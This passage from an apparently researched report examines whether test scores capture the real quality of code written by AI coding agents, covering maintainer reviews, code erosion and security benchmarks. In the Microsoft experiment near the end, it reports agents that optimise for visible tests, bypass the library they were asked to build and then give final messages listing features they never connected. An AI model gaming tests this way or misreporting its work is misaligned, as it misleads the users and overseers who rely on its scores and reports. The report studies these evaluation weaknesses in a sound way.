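The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many more changes passed the tests and drew only complaints about code quality. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

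An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, did count missing tests and documentation as faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed the tests the projects' developers had written. METR's staff, who were not maintainers of those projects, reviewed 15 attempts and judged that none could be merged without changes.

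Four of the 15 attempts had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or type rules, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do such tasks from scratch. In this tiny sample, problems other than core-function faults were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed.

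### Limits of the comparison

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style complaints. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks a project normally runs on each proposed change. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human change merged years earlier.

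Only weak evidence suggests that the gap is widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now several generations old. Two benchmarks give an idea of how current models would fare, though neither repeats METR's study. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with instructions that read like a message from a colleague. It reports how often solutions are correct, and how often they are correct and pass several quality checks. The last column here is calculated from those two figures.

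| Model | Correct | Correct and passes the quality checks | Share of correct solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

More than a third of the correct work from the best current models still fails the quality checks, though that is a smaller share than for models from earlier in 2026. The improvement hasn't been steady, since 31 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's correct work failed, less than for either of its successors, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

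No maintainer reviewed these solutions. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compared each one with an expert's solution, and their scores were averaged. Snorkel AI compared the models with human reviewers, then set a low pass mark of anything above 2 out of 5. This should keep unfair failures rare, although a good solution that takes an unusual approach may still score lower because it differs from the expert's.

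Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) relies more directly on maintainers, who wrote its grading criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns credit for the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 per cent. These scores mix correctness with quality, so they don't show how much working code a maintainer would refuse. Some criteria concern plain bugs. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring function, the model should fix both.

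### Code that agents extend over several rounds

Maintainers object to messy code because somebody has to change it later. Most benchmarks end after one change, so a model never has to work with the messy code it wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems divided into 196 "checkpoints", each adding requirements. An agent starts with an empty folder, and at each later checkpoint it receives the new specification and its existing code, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The tests are hidden and use the program only from outside, so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

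In one problem, an agent has to write a tool that searches source code. The tool needs to handle only Python at the first checkpoint. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The agent can scatter assumptions about Python throughout the program or put all language-specific code in one replaceable part. Both designs can pass the tests at the first checkpoint, but the difference between them begins to matter at the second.

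Orlanski and colleagues measure "verbosity" as the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Their other measure, "structural erosion", is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few overcomplicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions in a function. Each function has a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

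Erosion is the mass of all functions with complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. It runs from 0 to 1.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints. That measure is harsh because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so an early mistake can make the model fail every later checkpoint. GPT 5.5 passed all the newly added tests at 55 checkpoints.

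Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. It read its command-line options in a long loop, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options, and Opus never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

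To compare this with human code, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44. Popular projects scored about the same as hobby projects.

The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers based the list of wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written. The erosion measure doesn't have this bias. Erosion in the agents' code also grew about five times as fast per step, but the steps aren't alike. A checkpoint adds a feature to a small new program, whereas the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from the history of each project, and the projects were often much larger.

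It is also unclear how much the poor structure hurt the agents. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. The code may have become harder to extend, but a larger program with more requirements costs more to work on even when it is tidy. A direct test would have the same agent add the same feature to a clean and a messy version of the same program. SlopCodeBench has no such comparison, because every agent continues from its own code.

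### Are the standards just taste?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged. Most of their objections were probably minor, since they rated the average human change as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable. In 80 per cent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, though some of those differences correct real faults.

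Random disagreement of this kind doesn't explain METR's result. The adjustment allows for it, and the gap was much the same when METR counted every change rated more than 80 per cent complete as a success, a standard that about 85 per cent of the human changes met. Shared taste is harder to rule out as an explanation. If a project's maintainers all prefer some harmless convention, regular contributors will follow it, but a model may not. The adjustment wouldn't remove that difference, so it would appear in the results as a real shortcoming.

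Maintainers' standards may also change. METR's 2025 report raises the possibility that documentation, formatting and the like will matter less when AI maintains the code, because a model can type faster and hold more in short-term memory than a person. METR considers this somewhat unlikely, since such standards generally help as a project grows. Its 2026 study adds that maintainers may judge code differently once agents write and review more of it.

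A formatting rule might well disappear, but the objection to Opus's use of `LOG_WARNING` would remain, because any person or model changing that function would need to discover that some lines bypass it. A better way to sort the complaints is therefore by whether they predict trouble in a later change. Neither METR's study nor the two newer benchmarks followed the code through later changes.

Human projects have become at most slightly more eroded so far. Orlanski and colleagues could compare code from before and after January 2024, when AI assistance was becoming common, in 321 of the 473 repositories. Erosion rose by 0.014, and 59 per cent of the repositories became more eroded. Software tends to erode as it ages, so the rise may have little to do with AI or lower standards.

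### Machine checks and what happens when they become targets

A machine can check some of what maintainers care about. Linters, which enforce formatting and style rules, would probably have caught many of the formatting problems in METR's earlier study. Lu and colleagues also limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. They run the tests that a model writes on the original faulty code, where those tests should fail. This is a good way to catch tests that check nothing, although a test can also fail on the old code just because it calls a function that didn't exist yet.

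Lu and colleagues use a language model to review the change's readability and design against written instructions. They admit that these criteria are subjective. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author has to act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to get a bad solution past the grading, then write a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it.

Duplication and complexity can be counted without a judge, but the results depend on the counting method. The SlopCodeBench paper reports a verbosity of 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.42 for GPT 5.4 Mini. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, which describes a longer list of wasteful patterns, has a leaderboard that shows 0.30 and 0.33, which reverses the models' order.

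A programmer can also improve any such count without improving the code. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with 18 decisions, which gives it a complexity of 19 and a mass of 19 × √100 = 190. The program also has 19 simple functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 2 and a mass of 10, for another 190. Erosion is 190/380, or 0.5. If the programmer cuts the large function in half at an arbitrary point, leaving nine decisions in each part, both parts have a complexity of 10. That is not above the threshold, so erosion falls to 0, but a reader must now follow two functions that make sense only together.

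A model trained to reduce erosion could learn to make cuts like that, just as a model rewarded for code coverage could write tests that check almost nothing. The closest available evidence comes from prompting rather than training. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt that listed kinds of verbose and overengineered code to avoid. The table compares this prompt with a plain instruction to solve the problem. A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passed every test, old and new.

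| Model | Erosion, plain → anti-slop | Verbosity, plain → anti-slop | Checkpoints solved, plain → anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 22 → 22 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 21 → 18 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 29 → 18 |

With the prompt, GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the human average but solved 11 fewer checkpoints. Its code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, as it did for most models and prompts. Asking the models to write a plan first improved quality by less, and all three models solved fewer checkpoints.

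The lower scores don't prove that the models were gaming the measures. The models may have genuinely simplified the code but removed some necessary special cases along with the clutter, and a difference of a few checkpoints could be chance. But if less eroded code were much easier for an agent to extend, GPT 5.5 should have solved more checkpoints with the prompt, especially the later ones, which build on its own earlier code.

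## Working code with security holes

Messy code mostly makes work for whoever has to change it later, but a security hole can harm people on the day a program goes live, even if the program does everything its users ask of it. GenProg had already produced such a hole by removing an overflow check, and every test still passed.

Functional requirements concern what a program must do when people use it as intended, and a few well-chosen examples can check them fairly well. Security requirements concern what must never happen, whatever anybody sends to the program. This function looks up a customer's orders in a database:

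```python
def orders_for(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Suppose a function looks up a customer's orders by name, and its tests cover Alice, who has two orders, Bob, who has one, and a stranger, who has none. The function passes all three tests, but it pastes the name straight into a database command, with only quotation marks to show where the name ends. If the name contains a quotation mark, as O'Brien does, the database reads the rest of the name as part of the command. A customer named O'Brien gets an error message, but an attacker who chooses the text carefully can change the command and read every customer's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as an instruction.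 The fixed function gives the same answers for Alice, Bob and the stranger, so it passes the same tests as the vulnerable one.

A security hole is dangerous even when few inputs trigger it. The leap-year function was wrong for only 3 years in 400, and most users would never have noticed. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and needs to find only one that works.

A program that does nothing has no security holes, so security alone is a useless goal. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) warns that when a benchmark tests function and security on separate tasks, a model can earn a high security score with useless code. Newer benchmarks therefore run both kinds of test on the same program.

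### BaxBench and SusVibes

BaxBench (2025) has models write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and answers requests. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each to be written in 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote functional tests and a set of attacks for each application, and the benchmark starts the model's server and runs both against it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a security hole, because the server has visibly done something it shouldn't, but a server that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

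*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the experts had missed by having GPT-5 write new functional tests and attacks for the same 28 applications. The old and new functional tests agreed on 80.9 per cent of programs, but the new attacks marked more than twice as many programs insecure. The researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one unsound. For 11 applications, the new attacks tested the same weakness more thoroughly, and for 6 they covered kinds of weakness that the experts hadn't tested. The new attacks also missed some weaknesses, mostly because they didn't test for passwords stored in readable form.

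On BaxBench, 81 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs worked, and 60 per cent both worked and resisted the attacks. On 40 new applications that the tool generated, 83 per cent worked and 36 per cent did both. Some of the drop from 60 to 36 per cent probably comes from more thorough attacks rather than harder applications.

To build the SusVibes benchmark, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features from open-source Python projects in which a developer had left a vulnerability that was later fixed. They removed each feature and had coding agents write it again from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. The researchers took the functional tests from the project and the security tests from the later fix, and revised any security test that depended on how the developers wrote that fix.

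The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 running in a program called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0 per cent of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8 per cent of the tasks, so nearly four in five of its working solutions had a security hole.

One task was to write Django's function for checking a password. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that it takes about as long as a real check. The agent's version returned "false" immediately. That is the right answer, but an attacker can tell from the quick reply that the account exists. A test that compares outputs can't detect this.

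Those agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. Telling them which kind of weakness to avoid raised the share of secure solutions only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, while the share of working solutions fell from 57.0 to 55.4 per cent. When the agents instead had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, 14.5 per cent of solutions were secure and only 50.0 per cent worked.

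### Results for 2026 models

Endor Labs, a security company, runs newer agents on SusVibes tasks and tells them to follow security best practices. It gives no credit for solutions that an agent looked up or recalled from training. In March 2026, Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reported that 84.4 per cent of solutions from Claude Opus 4.6, running in the Cursor editor, worked, and 7.8 per cent both worked and were secure. By September, Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, had reached 87.2 and 37.4 per cent (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). The secure share rose almost fivefold while the working share barely changed, though the surrounding software also differed, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still had the security hole.

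The newer *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers more programming languages, seven in all, with 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions never mention security. The hidden security tests replay an attack on the running program.

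Six agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of the tasks, but working and secure code for only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5 did best. The researchers favoured vulnerabilities whose fixes spanned many files and lines, so these rates don't apply to everyday code.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with four of the models, adding a one-sentence reminder to write code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The figures without the reminder are calculated from the published changes.

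| Model | Working, without → with reminder | Working and secure, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the models, one sentence helped far more than the detailed hints had on SusVibes. These models were newer, and the SusVibes agents already had a general reminder, so the hints had less to add. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a lack of knowledge about secure coding. But the improvement suggests that the models already had the knowledge they needed for many tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently write secure code for about a fifth of the tasks where it hadn't before, when neither the request nor the functional requirements called for it.

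### Which holes remain

The six models did best on memory safety, where 34.3 per cent of attempts were working and secure. Careful programmers ordinarily make the necessary checks, such as making sure that data fits the space set aside for it. The figure was 0.7 per cent for weaknesses that expose private information and 2.4 per cent for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address it shouldn't. These last two groups contain only seven or eight vulnerabilities each, but every model did badly on both.

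To prevent such holes, a programmer has to know which data a reply may reveal and which addresses are off limits, and nobody had stated these policies. For the three models that benefited from the reminder, it brought memory safety and some other groups to about 50 per cent, but these two groups stayed near the bottom.

Testing one's own work doesn't help much with security if the tests are all functional. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote its own test script, which it expanded from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug with corrupt files. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the default setting of a file-reading library, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6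 Sol used the library's safe setting and passed all the tests.

At least one of the six models wrote a working and secure program for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best model alone. This only helps if somebody knows which program is the secure one. Haynes (2026) makes the same point in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* about Fable 5.1's patches for Endor Labs, where people would have to read every patch to find the secure ones, at a cost of roughly $7,800.

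### Security tests and static analysis as judges

A static analyser is a tool that reads code without running it and flags patterns that its rules treat as dangerous. It takes less work than testing with attacks, because nobody has to write an attack for the particular program. A typical rule would flag the function for looking up orders, because that function builds a database command by joining strings. But as *SPLASH* (2026) notes, a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Code coverage can also miss code that is absent, as the missing century rule showed.

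In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, with other security verdicts on three sets of Python tasks. The other verdicts come from security tests for SecEvalPlus, attacks for BaxBench and a language model for RiskyPy. The table covers working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

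| Tasks | Insecure programs that the analysers flagged | Secure programs that the analysers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4%) | 3 of 132 (2%) |
| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32%) | 35 of 98 (36%) |
| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (94%) | 99 of 115 (86%) |

The analysers missed nearly all the security holes on SecEvalPlus. They flagged nearly every program on RiskyPy, whose makers chose tasks that tend to trigger analyser warnings. On BaxBench, they flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones, so a warning there was not evidence of a security hole.

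The other judges make mistakes too, so some of the "secure" programs in the table may have holes. BaxBench's attacks miss many of them, as the AutoBaxBuilder comparison showed. Two software engineering experts labelled the same 50 programs to check the language model on RiskyPy, and they agreed on only 33. One expert labelled 30 of the 50 secure, and the other labelled 17 secure.

The most common warning on BaxBench concerned servers that accept connections on every network address, which the tasks require. Lunghi and colleagues showed models such warnings as they wrote code and told them to put the task first if the two conflicted. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting anyway, typically leaving a server that neither outside users nor the attacks could reach. With one form of this guidance, the share of DeepSeek's programs that an attack broke fell from 32.1 to 22.2 per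 cent, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9 to 48.0 per cent, and the share that both worked and was secure fell from 38.9 to 28.6 per cent.

Security tests can also reject secure programs. A website might protect a private page by refusing the request or by redirecting the visitor to a login form, and a test written for one method may reject a site that uses the other. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests that check whether an attack succeeds, not where or how the program stops it. The rate of false rejections was 83 per cent lower with these tests than with human-written security tests.

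Wu and colleagues found that many of the security tests in one of their source collections inspected the text of the code rather than its behavior, and that a solution could pass some of them by including certain comments. They had experts rewrite the tests so that each one attacks the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed.

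Running attacks against a program tests its security better than static analysis does, if someone has written good attacks for the task. Static analysis catches a few well-known patterns with little effort, but a clean report is little evidence that the rest of the program is secure. Neither method covers every input, whereas a formal proof of a security property would.

### Security in the reward

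If a model's reward depends only on functional tests, the two versions of the order function get the same reward. Adding a security score is the obvious remedy, but a poorly designed score can reward code that doesn't work. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a small pilot that included warnings from Bandit in the reward. The trained model's code produced no warnings, but it passed at least one functional test on only 5 per cent of the problems. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a trained vulnerability detector as the reward. Because empty code would always count as safe, the method also rewards the model for keeping the length and structure of its code close to what it wrote before training.

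A security score can also rise without the code becoming safer. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini revise its programs over five rounds, using feedback from one of four judges. They then compared each judge's verdict with the results of hidden functional and security tests.

| Judge giving the feedback | Change in programs the judge called secure | Change in programs that passed the hidden tests |
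|---|---|---|
| FALCON, which runs attacks and examines what happened | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | none |
| Language model writing attack tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The last judge has the oracle problem, because the model must know the right result of each attack in advance. FALCON, the researchers' own system, separates writing attacks from judging their results. One model writes hostile inputs without predicting the outcome. FALCON then runs them and checks the record of what the program did for signs of harm, such as a planted secret appearing in the output. It uses fixed rules where it can and a language model for unclear cases. It also discards attacks that only appear to succeed, for example because they perform the forbidden operation themselves.

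Le and colleagues then used these judgements to train two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B. They compared FALCON with a reward from static analysis and one from a model trained to score security. Every model improved on the reward it was trained with, but those trained with FALCON did best on hidden tests. Models trained with FALCON and either of the other rewards did better still. During training, FALCON penalised a program only when a fixed rule had detected actual harm, not when the case was unclear. This lets some insecure programs through, but penalising secure ones could teach a model to write overcautious code that works less well.

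The quality of security tests matters in training too. In the AuraForge study, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on feature requests from real projects. With human-written security tests, its functional score rose by 14.9 percentage points and its security score by 4.4. With model-written tests, the gains were 19.7 and 6.2 points. The functional score may have risen more with the model-written tests because fewer good programs lost their reward by failing an unfair security test. Even with these better tests, the functional gain was about three times the security gain.

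These averages cover many kinds of weakness, so they don't show whether a model trained to avoid some kinds will also avoid kinds that the reward ignored. In the reminder experiment, a general request for security prevented many weaknesses that have a standard defence but almost none that depend on an unstated policy. That experiment changed the prompt and not the model, but training on easily tested weaknesses might also fail to prevent the ones that depend on an unstated policy.

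### Human code has holes too

People write insecure code as well. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human developer first wrote insecurely, so the original human code would score zero on security. Most of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' benchmark also come from publicly recorded vulnerabilities. This makes the tasks realistic but rules out a fair comparison between models and people, because the researchers left out all the features that developers had written securely. Lunghi and colleagues cite comparisons with human-written code in which models' code had its own types of vulnerability, but this doesn't show how common vulnerabilities are in either. A proper baseline would require giving developers the same requests and running the same hidden tests on their code.

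The objection is therefore a good answer to anyone who uses these benchmarks to argue that models write less secure code than people do. But it doesn't make functional tests any better at detecting security holes, since they pass the vulnerable order function whoever wrote it. Using these tests as a training reward may also do more damage than one developer's mistake, which stays in one project until somebody fixes it. A model rewarded for the same mistake becomes more likely to repeat it wherever people use the model.

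## A perfect test score for a library that was never used

The right attack can expose a security hole because the hole is a fault in how a program behaves, but tests of behaviour can't show whether correct code is in the right place. The location matters when somebody asks for a library, which is code meant for other programs to use. In a Microsoft experiment published in June 2026, one coding agent passed 221 of 222 tests for a library it hadn't written.

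In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, the interface components Microsoft uses in Office and other products. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web interfaces. The new version had to use Angular, a different framework, and let users sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos". The React code served as the specification, which left little doubt about how the table should behave. Both agents used GitHub Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

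### Why the tests needed a demo

A table component does nothing until an application puts it on a page. The 222 tests therefore opened a demo application in a browser and used it as a person would, for example by clicking a column heading and checking that the rows changed order. The tests could run on any demo whose pages had the expected names.

This is a normal way to test interface components, but it leaves a loophole. A demo can sort its rows by calling the library's sorting code or with a few lines of its own. The page looks the same either way, so the tests give the same result.

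Each agent made three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. In the first condition, the agent couldn't run the tests. In the second, it could, but was instructed to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, that warning was removed, and the agent was instructed to run the tests, fix any failures and run them again. It could stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

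Ma and colleagues call the tests hidden because the agents never saw the test code, only each test's name and whether it passed. By this report's definition, the tests were visible in the second and third conditions, because the agents could run them while working.

### The scores and the audit

Besides the score, the researchers checked whether each demo actually used the library for sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation. Each feature could be:

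- **connected**, if the demo calls the library's code for it;
- **unused**, if the library has complete code for it but the demo has its own copy and never calls the library's;
- **absent**, if the library has no code for it or only displays it. One library drew the handle for resizing a column, but only the demo calculated the column's new width.

A script checked this by looking for places where the demo's code refers to the library's. It ignored references that only import a type definition, since those have no effect at run time. It counted other doubtful cases in the agents' favor, so it may have missed some unused features.

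| Agent | Access to the tests | Score in each run, out of 222 | Unused or absent features in each run, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 (researchers' demos) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 (researchers' demos) |
| GPT-5.5 | with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
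| GPT-5.5 | without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the demo did some of the library's work itself. Of the 48 features across those runs, 12 were unused and 8 were absent. In the worst case, GPT-5.5 wrote no library and put everything in one file of 1,758 lines. In its final message, it listed standalone table components, sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had implemented.

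To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues applied mutation testing to whole features. They replaced the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then reran that feature's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 in a Claude run with the same overall score of 222. The researchers repeated this for all 12 unused features, and no test results changed. For the three connected features they tried, 12, 15 and 7 tests failed.

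An unused library may still work. The tests never ran its code, so their results don't show whether it does. The researchers could have found out by connecting the unused libraries to their own demos, but they scored them only through the agents' demos.

### What changed when agents could run the tests

Access to the tests made the agents work much longer. Claude's runs took 17 to 27 minutes without access. With access, they took 65 to 221 minutes, and Claude ran the tests 35 to 114 times per run. The extra work raised the number of passing tests from 148–189 to 221 or 222 in every run that used the tests.

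Without access, the agents relied mainly on unit tests they wrote themselves, which didn't cover most of the clicking and dragging. One Claude agent considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic. Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that agents' own test suites miss many faults.

With access, the agents also neglected work that the tests didn't check. Each of the three Claude runs without access produced 10 or 11 files of unit tests and a packaging file, which lets other people install the library. The six runs with access produced neither, even in the four where the demo used the library for every feature. The missing packaging file may be partly due to a different choice of build tools, but GPT-5.5 also stopped writing its own tests when it had access.

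GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in five of six runs with access, and Claude in two of six. Both of Claude's bypasses happened in runs without the warning, but this is weak evidence that the warning helped, because both would fall in that group by chance one time in five even if the warning had no effect.

In the remaining GPT-5.5 run, the agent looked at the test runner's help text once and never ran the tests. It finished in about 9 minutes and delivered a library without a demo. The library scored 161 when the researchers supplied a demo. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that using the tests, rather than merely having access to them, causes the problem. But this agent had no opportunity to bypass its library, because it didn't write a demo.

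The same difficulty affects the main comparison. Ma and colleagues say that none of the runs without access included a demo, so they wrote the demos and connected them to the libraries themselves. (This is hard to reconcile with one Claude agent's final message, which mentioned a demo application with sorting and selection.) The clean audits for those runs therefore don't show what the agents would have done in their own demos.

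A fairer comparison is how many features the libraries had any code for. They had code for 23 of 24 features when agents had no access, all 24 when agents had access and the warning, and 16 when agents had access without the warning. So in this small sample, access alone didn't make agents leave features out of the library. The count fell substantially only under the third set of instructions, which differed from the second in several ways.

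Even a careful person can confuse a demo's behaviour with a library's. One of the researchers' own demos supplied some navigation that the library lacked, and removing it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

In 10 of the 11 runs where an agent wrote a demo, the demo's keyboard navigation still used the library. The task asked for this feature as "directives", which a programmer attaches to elements of the page, but for sorting and selection as "services", which are objects the demo has to call. Ma and colleagues suggest this difference may matter. Perhaps the agents bypassed the library where writing the code again was easier than calling it.

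### Whether the tests set the wrong target

Ma and colleagues call this behaviour "building to the test" and distinguish it from cheating. The passes were honest under the definition used here, because the agents didn't change the tests or read their source code, and a correct library would pass all 222 tests, as the React original did.

That argument shows that the tests didn't penalise a correct solution, but not that they were a good target. The task required a reusable library, but no test checked for one, so a project without a library could score 221. If the test score were a training reward, the GPT-5.5 run with three unused features would get the same reward as a Claude run with no unused features, since both scored 222.

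The intent was also explicit, unlike when somebody asked for a leap-year function without thinking about the year 1500. The instructions for every run included the reuse requirement and a note that the automatic checks covered only part of the required behaviour.

It is less clear whether the agents knew they were falling short. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and it left three features out of the library. Ma and colleagues think such remarks favour the view that agents knowingly game the score, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the agents weren't cheating. But a Claude agent also set out to find "the minimum implementation needed" for the tests, yet its library was fully connected. The mistaken final messages suggest that at least some agents didn't notice what was missing.

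### Would one structural test have been enough?

An automatic test can check how a program is organised as well as what it does. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had models build a small web service under rules such as a ban on one component importing another, and checked the imports with a program. A test requiring the demo to call the library's code for each feature would have rejected all seven affected runs in the Microsoft experiment.

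An agent that knew about the rule could satisfy it with a token call and ignore the result. The researchers' audit has the same weakness, but this didn't matter because the agents weren't trying to pass it. A check that disables the library's code is harder to evade, but someone first has to find the right code in each library because the agents chose their own internal designs.

*CodeSpec* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which combines tests of behaviour with tests of whether each required part exists, whether the parts are connected as intended and whether the right data passes between them. A demo that kept its own list of selected rows should fail the data check. Canedo reports a pass rate of 71.8 per cent on complex tasks with CodeSpec, compared with 43.8 per cent with written specifications. Adding structural rules can also make a task harder, and Canedo cites another study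 in which it lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points.

Someone still has to define "reusable" in terms a program can check. *ContextCov* (2026) converts written instructions for agents into automatic checks, including checks on the boundaries between parts of a program. For requirements that depend on meaning, it produces guidelines for a reviewer instead. Reuse probably needs both automatic checks and review, since a demo could call a library that works only with that demo's data.

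A more direct test is to use the library in a program that its author didn't write. In *The Check Becomes the Spec*, a practitioner's response to the experiment, Crosley recommends importing the finished library as a stranger would. Ma and colleagues did much the same for the runs without access, but each library had a different interface, so they needed six separate demos of 1,240 to 3,392 lines. Prescribing the interface would let one demo test every library, but the agent would do less of the design.

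Real use can also reveal more than additional tests. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents recreated existing utilities, including `make`, which programmers use to build software. Some of the agents' tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything. Building real software with the new `make` was a much stronger check than tests derived from its specification.

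*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check by having other agents write programs with each library. A library that can't be installed scores zero. But test results alone don't show whether a library was useful, because programs written without any library passed 86.4 per cent of the tests, about the same as those written with one. The researchers therefore also measure how much simpler the library makes the code.

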